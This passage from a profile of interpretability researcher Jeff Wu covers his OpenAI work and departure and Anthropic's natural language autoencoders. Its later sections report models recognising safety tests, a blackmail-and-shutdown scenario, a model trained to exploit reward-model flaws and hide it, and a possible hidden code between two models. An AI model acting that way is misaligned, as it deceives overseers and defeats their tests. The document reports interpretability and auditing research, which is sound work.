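- **Are expected concepts there?** They checked 61 datasets for concepts they thought a good autoencoder should find, such as the language of a text, and looked for a single feature that tracked each one.
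- **Can a simple rule predict when a feature is active?** They tried to describe features by short patterns of tokens, and counted both missed activations and false alarms. This was meant to catch mistakes like the one about "stop".
- **Does a feature have a specific effect?** Wu studied this one. In a small version of GPT-2, removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% when the team removed one of the model's raw activations.

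Autoencoders with more features generally did better on these tests. The first result is sobering, though. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares using the autoencoder with deleting the activations. That score is misleadingly high because deleting the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which lists Wu first among its authors, OpenAI showed a feature that responds to phrases about people and things being flawed. Many other features had no clear pattern, and the team had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. Covering all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. Even then, researchers would know only which features are present at one point in the model, not how the model computes and uses them.

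The team had started on that last problem with *Transformer Debugger*, a tool it released in March 2024. It combines automatic explanations with sparse autoencoders so that a researcher can find and intervene on the parts of a small language model that lead to a particular behaviour. Wu was one of its eleven contributors.

#### Have such features proved useful?

OpenAI had hoped to use the 16 million features it found in GPT-4 to monitor and steer its models. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that Wu co-wrote, still listed better methods and better applications to specific goals among the field's needs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, and sparse autoencoders are one of its tools. OpenAI later wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* that this approach had "so far been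 less immediately useful", though it might in principle explain a model's behaviour more completely. This was a judgment on the whole field, not a test of the GPT-4 features.

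## What has he said about OpenAI since leaving, and what does he do at Anthropic?

Wu left OpenAI in 2024, in the months after the Superalignment team broke up. He has since criticized the company at least twice, in an interview and in a legal brief with eleven other former employees. By January 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he co-wrote a paper on turning a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into readable text.

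### Leaving OpenAI

Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left, ten months into its planned four years. Some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

*Exodus at OpenAI*, an August article in Fortune (Goldman, 2024), lists Wu among eight people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and left after the two leaders. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The list also includes Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper, Steven Bills, first author of the neuron paper, and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

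The article's main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left. He thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

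None of this explains why Wu left. Kokotajlo could not speak to everyone's reasons, Goldman does not quote Wu, and Wu doesn't appear to have given a reason elsewhere.

In September 2024, Wu told the news site Vox that OpenAI's nonprofit had lost its power, and that AI companies have a default incentive to disregard some of the costs and risks of their work. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board was later supposed to control the commercial business. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days, and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. That episode makes Wu's claim about the nonprofit plausible. His claim about incentives applies to every AI company, including Anthropic.

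### The former employees' brief

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, claiming that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Wu, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them.

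OpenAI was then planning to restructure its business. The former employees argued that the nonprofit should keep control and described meetings and memos in which OpenAI had presented that control as central to its mission. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them.

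The harshest words in the filing came from only one of them, Todor Markov, who by then also worked at Anthropic. In a separate declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity", and nothing connects Wu to that remark. Markov added that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, had the same structure. The comparison is awkward for Wu, but it doesn't address the complaint, because Anthropic never promised its staff that a nonprofit would be in charge.

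Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief when she ruled on motions to dismiss parts of the case. At that stage a court mostly considers whether the accusations would amount to a legal claim if true, so first-hand accounts of what happened inside the company had little relevance to her decision.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and later that year it completed the change to a public benefit corporation. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blog essay critical of the company, points out that its mission statement no longer includes the word "safely" or a phrase about being free of the need for financial return. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate trade secrets suit by his company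 xAI (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### The move to Anthropic

The earliest evidence that Wu works at Anthropic is a footnote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). It lists him there in January 2025 and notes that he did his work on the review before joining. So he probably moved in the second half of 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. His exact start date, job title and team are unclear, because the review and the 2026 paper described below give only the company's name, and his résumé still lists OpenAI as his current employer.

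That 2026 paper introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Wu is thirteenth of its twenty authors, in a run of nine listed alphabetically, so his position is little guide to how much he contributed. Kit Fraser-Taliente, one of three equal first authors, invented the method during a fellowship at Anthropic. Wu had worked with two of the other authors at OpenAI, with Daniel Ziegler on learning from human preferences and with Dan Mossing on explaining neurons.

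### Turning activations into text

Sparse autoencoders split activations into features, but somebody still has to work out what each feature means. An NLA produces a description that people can read directly.

The method resembles the 2023 neuron project, but it uses an explanation's score as the training signal. Each explanation also covers everything the model is computing at one layer and one point in a text, whereas the earlier project explained one neuron at a time.

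#### The two models

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a target model, the one they want to understand, and make two altered copies of it:

1. **The activation verbalizer** gets a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs.
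2. **The activation reconstructor** sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. It keeps just the early layers of the target model, up to the layer that the activation came from.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $\text{AR}(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

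$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor has a loss of 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

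The reconstructor learns by adjusting its parameters to shrink the difference between its copy and the original. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is text. It uses reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. As in RLHF, training also penalizes drift.

#### The warm start

Plain copies of the target model do badly at this. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

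The team therefore began with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut off passages at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

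The warm start also means the verbalizer first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

#### Does the text mean what it appears to mean?

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code, with one encoding information in odd word choices and the other decoding it. To check for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

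They also tested whether editing an explanation could change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation (and "carrots" to "cheese"), converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually chose "mouse" or "house".

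This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. It is still better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the edit changed the behaviour in the direction the text predicted.

### Auditing Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not, and they found such examples in the training data.

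In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method based on sparse autoencoder features supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

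#### Does the model know it is being tested?

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it as a test, since the model may then behave better than it would in real use. Researchers usually notice this recognition only when it appears in the model's output.

In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, information it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

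The team then took 50 random points from each of many transcripts and counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives some of the results:

| Where the transcripts came from | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
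| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, Claude never openly stated suspicion. The NLA found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

Because nobody can check these figures against what the model really "believed", the researchers could only change the conditions and see whether the figures changed as expected. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations tested, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested also had the expected effect.

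The comparisons between the percentages mean more than the percentages, because checking more points in each transcript would raise the percentages. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 random points often missed the short passage where the model mentioned it.

#### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned, for example, that reward models give high scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate whether or not the dish called for it. Wu and his colleagues had seen a simpler form of this problem in 2020, when their summarizer learned to exploit errors in its reward model.

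An AI agent then investigated the model to find the motive behind its odd habits. With NLAs and no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% when it had only other tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

Even the better tool had a low success rate. When the agent could search the original pretraining text, where researchers had planted documents about the supposed flaws, it did well by searching alone, and the NLA didn't improve its results. So the method helps most when investigators don't have the relevant data or don't know where to look.

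### Invented details

The most serious weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. In the couplet experiment, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention.

Many of the false claims were still close to the subject. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appeared at several nearby points was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. The team therefore reads explanations for their themes and tries to confirm anything important by another method.

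The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but an invented thought is much harder to catch, and claims about thoughts are the reason to use an NLA.

More training may not fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. The two results come from different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but neither suggests that accuracy improves by itself. Chen proposes training the second model to learn the whole range of activations that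 would fit an explanation, instead of producing a single best guess as in the original method. In tests on three families of open models, this kept most of the benefit and slowed the growth of invented details.

Mossing has also kept working on the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with a set of extensions, some of which let an NLA use activations from several layers and several points in a text. They also found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could make some of the auditing results worse, so a better reconstruction evidently doesn't always mean a better explanation.

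The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. The finished NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Anthropic considered this too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

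Even so, Anthropic increasingly needs ways to look inside its models. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, Wu's co-author on the NLA paper, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. He argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
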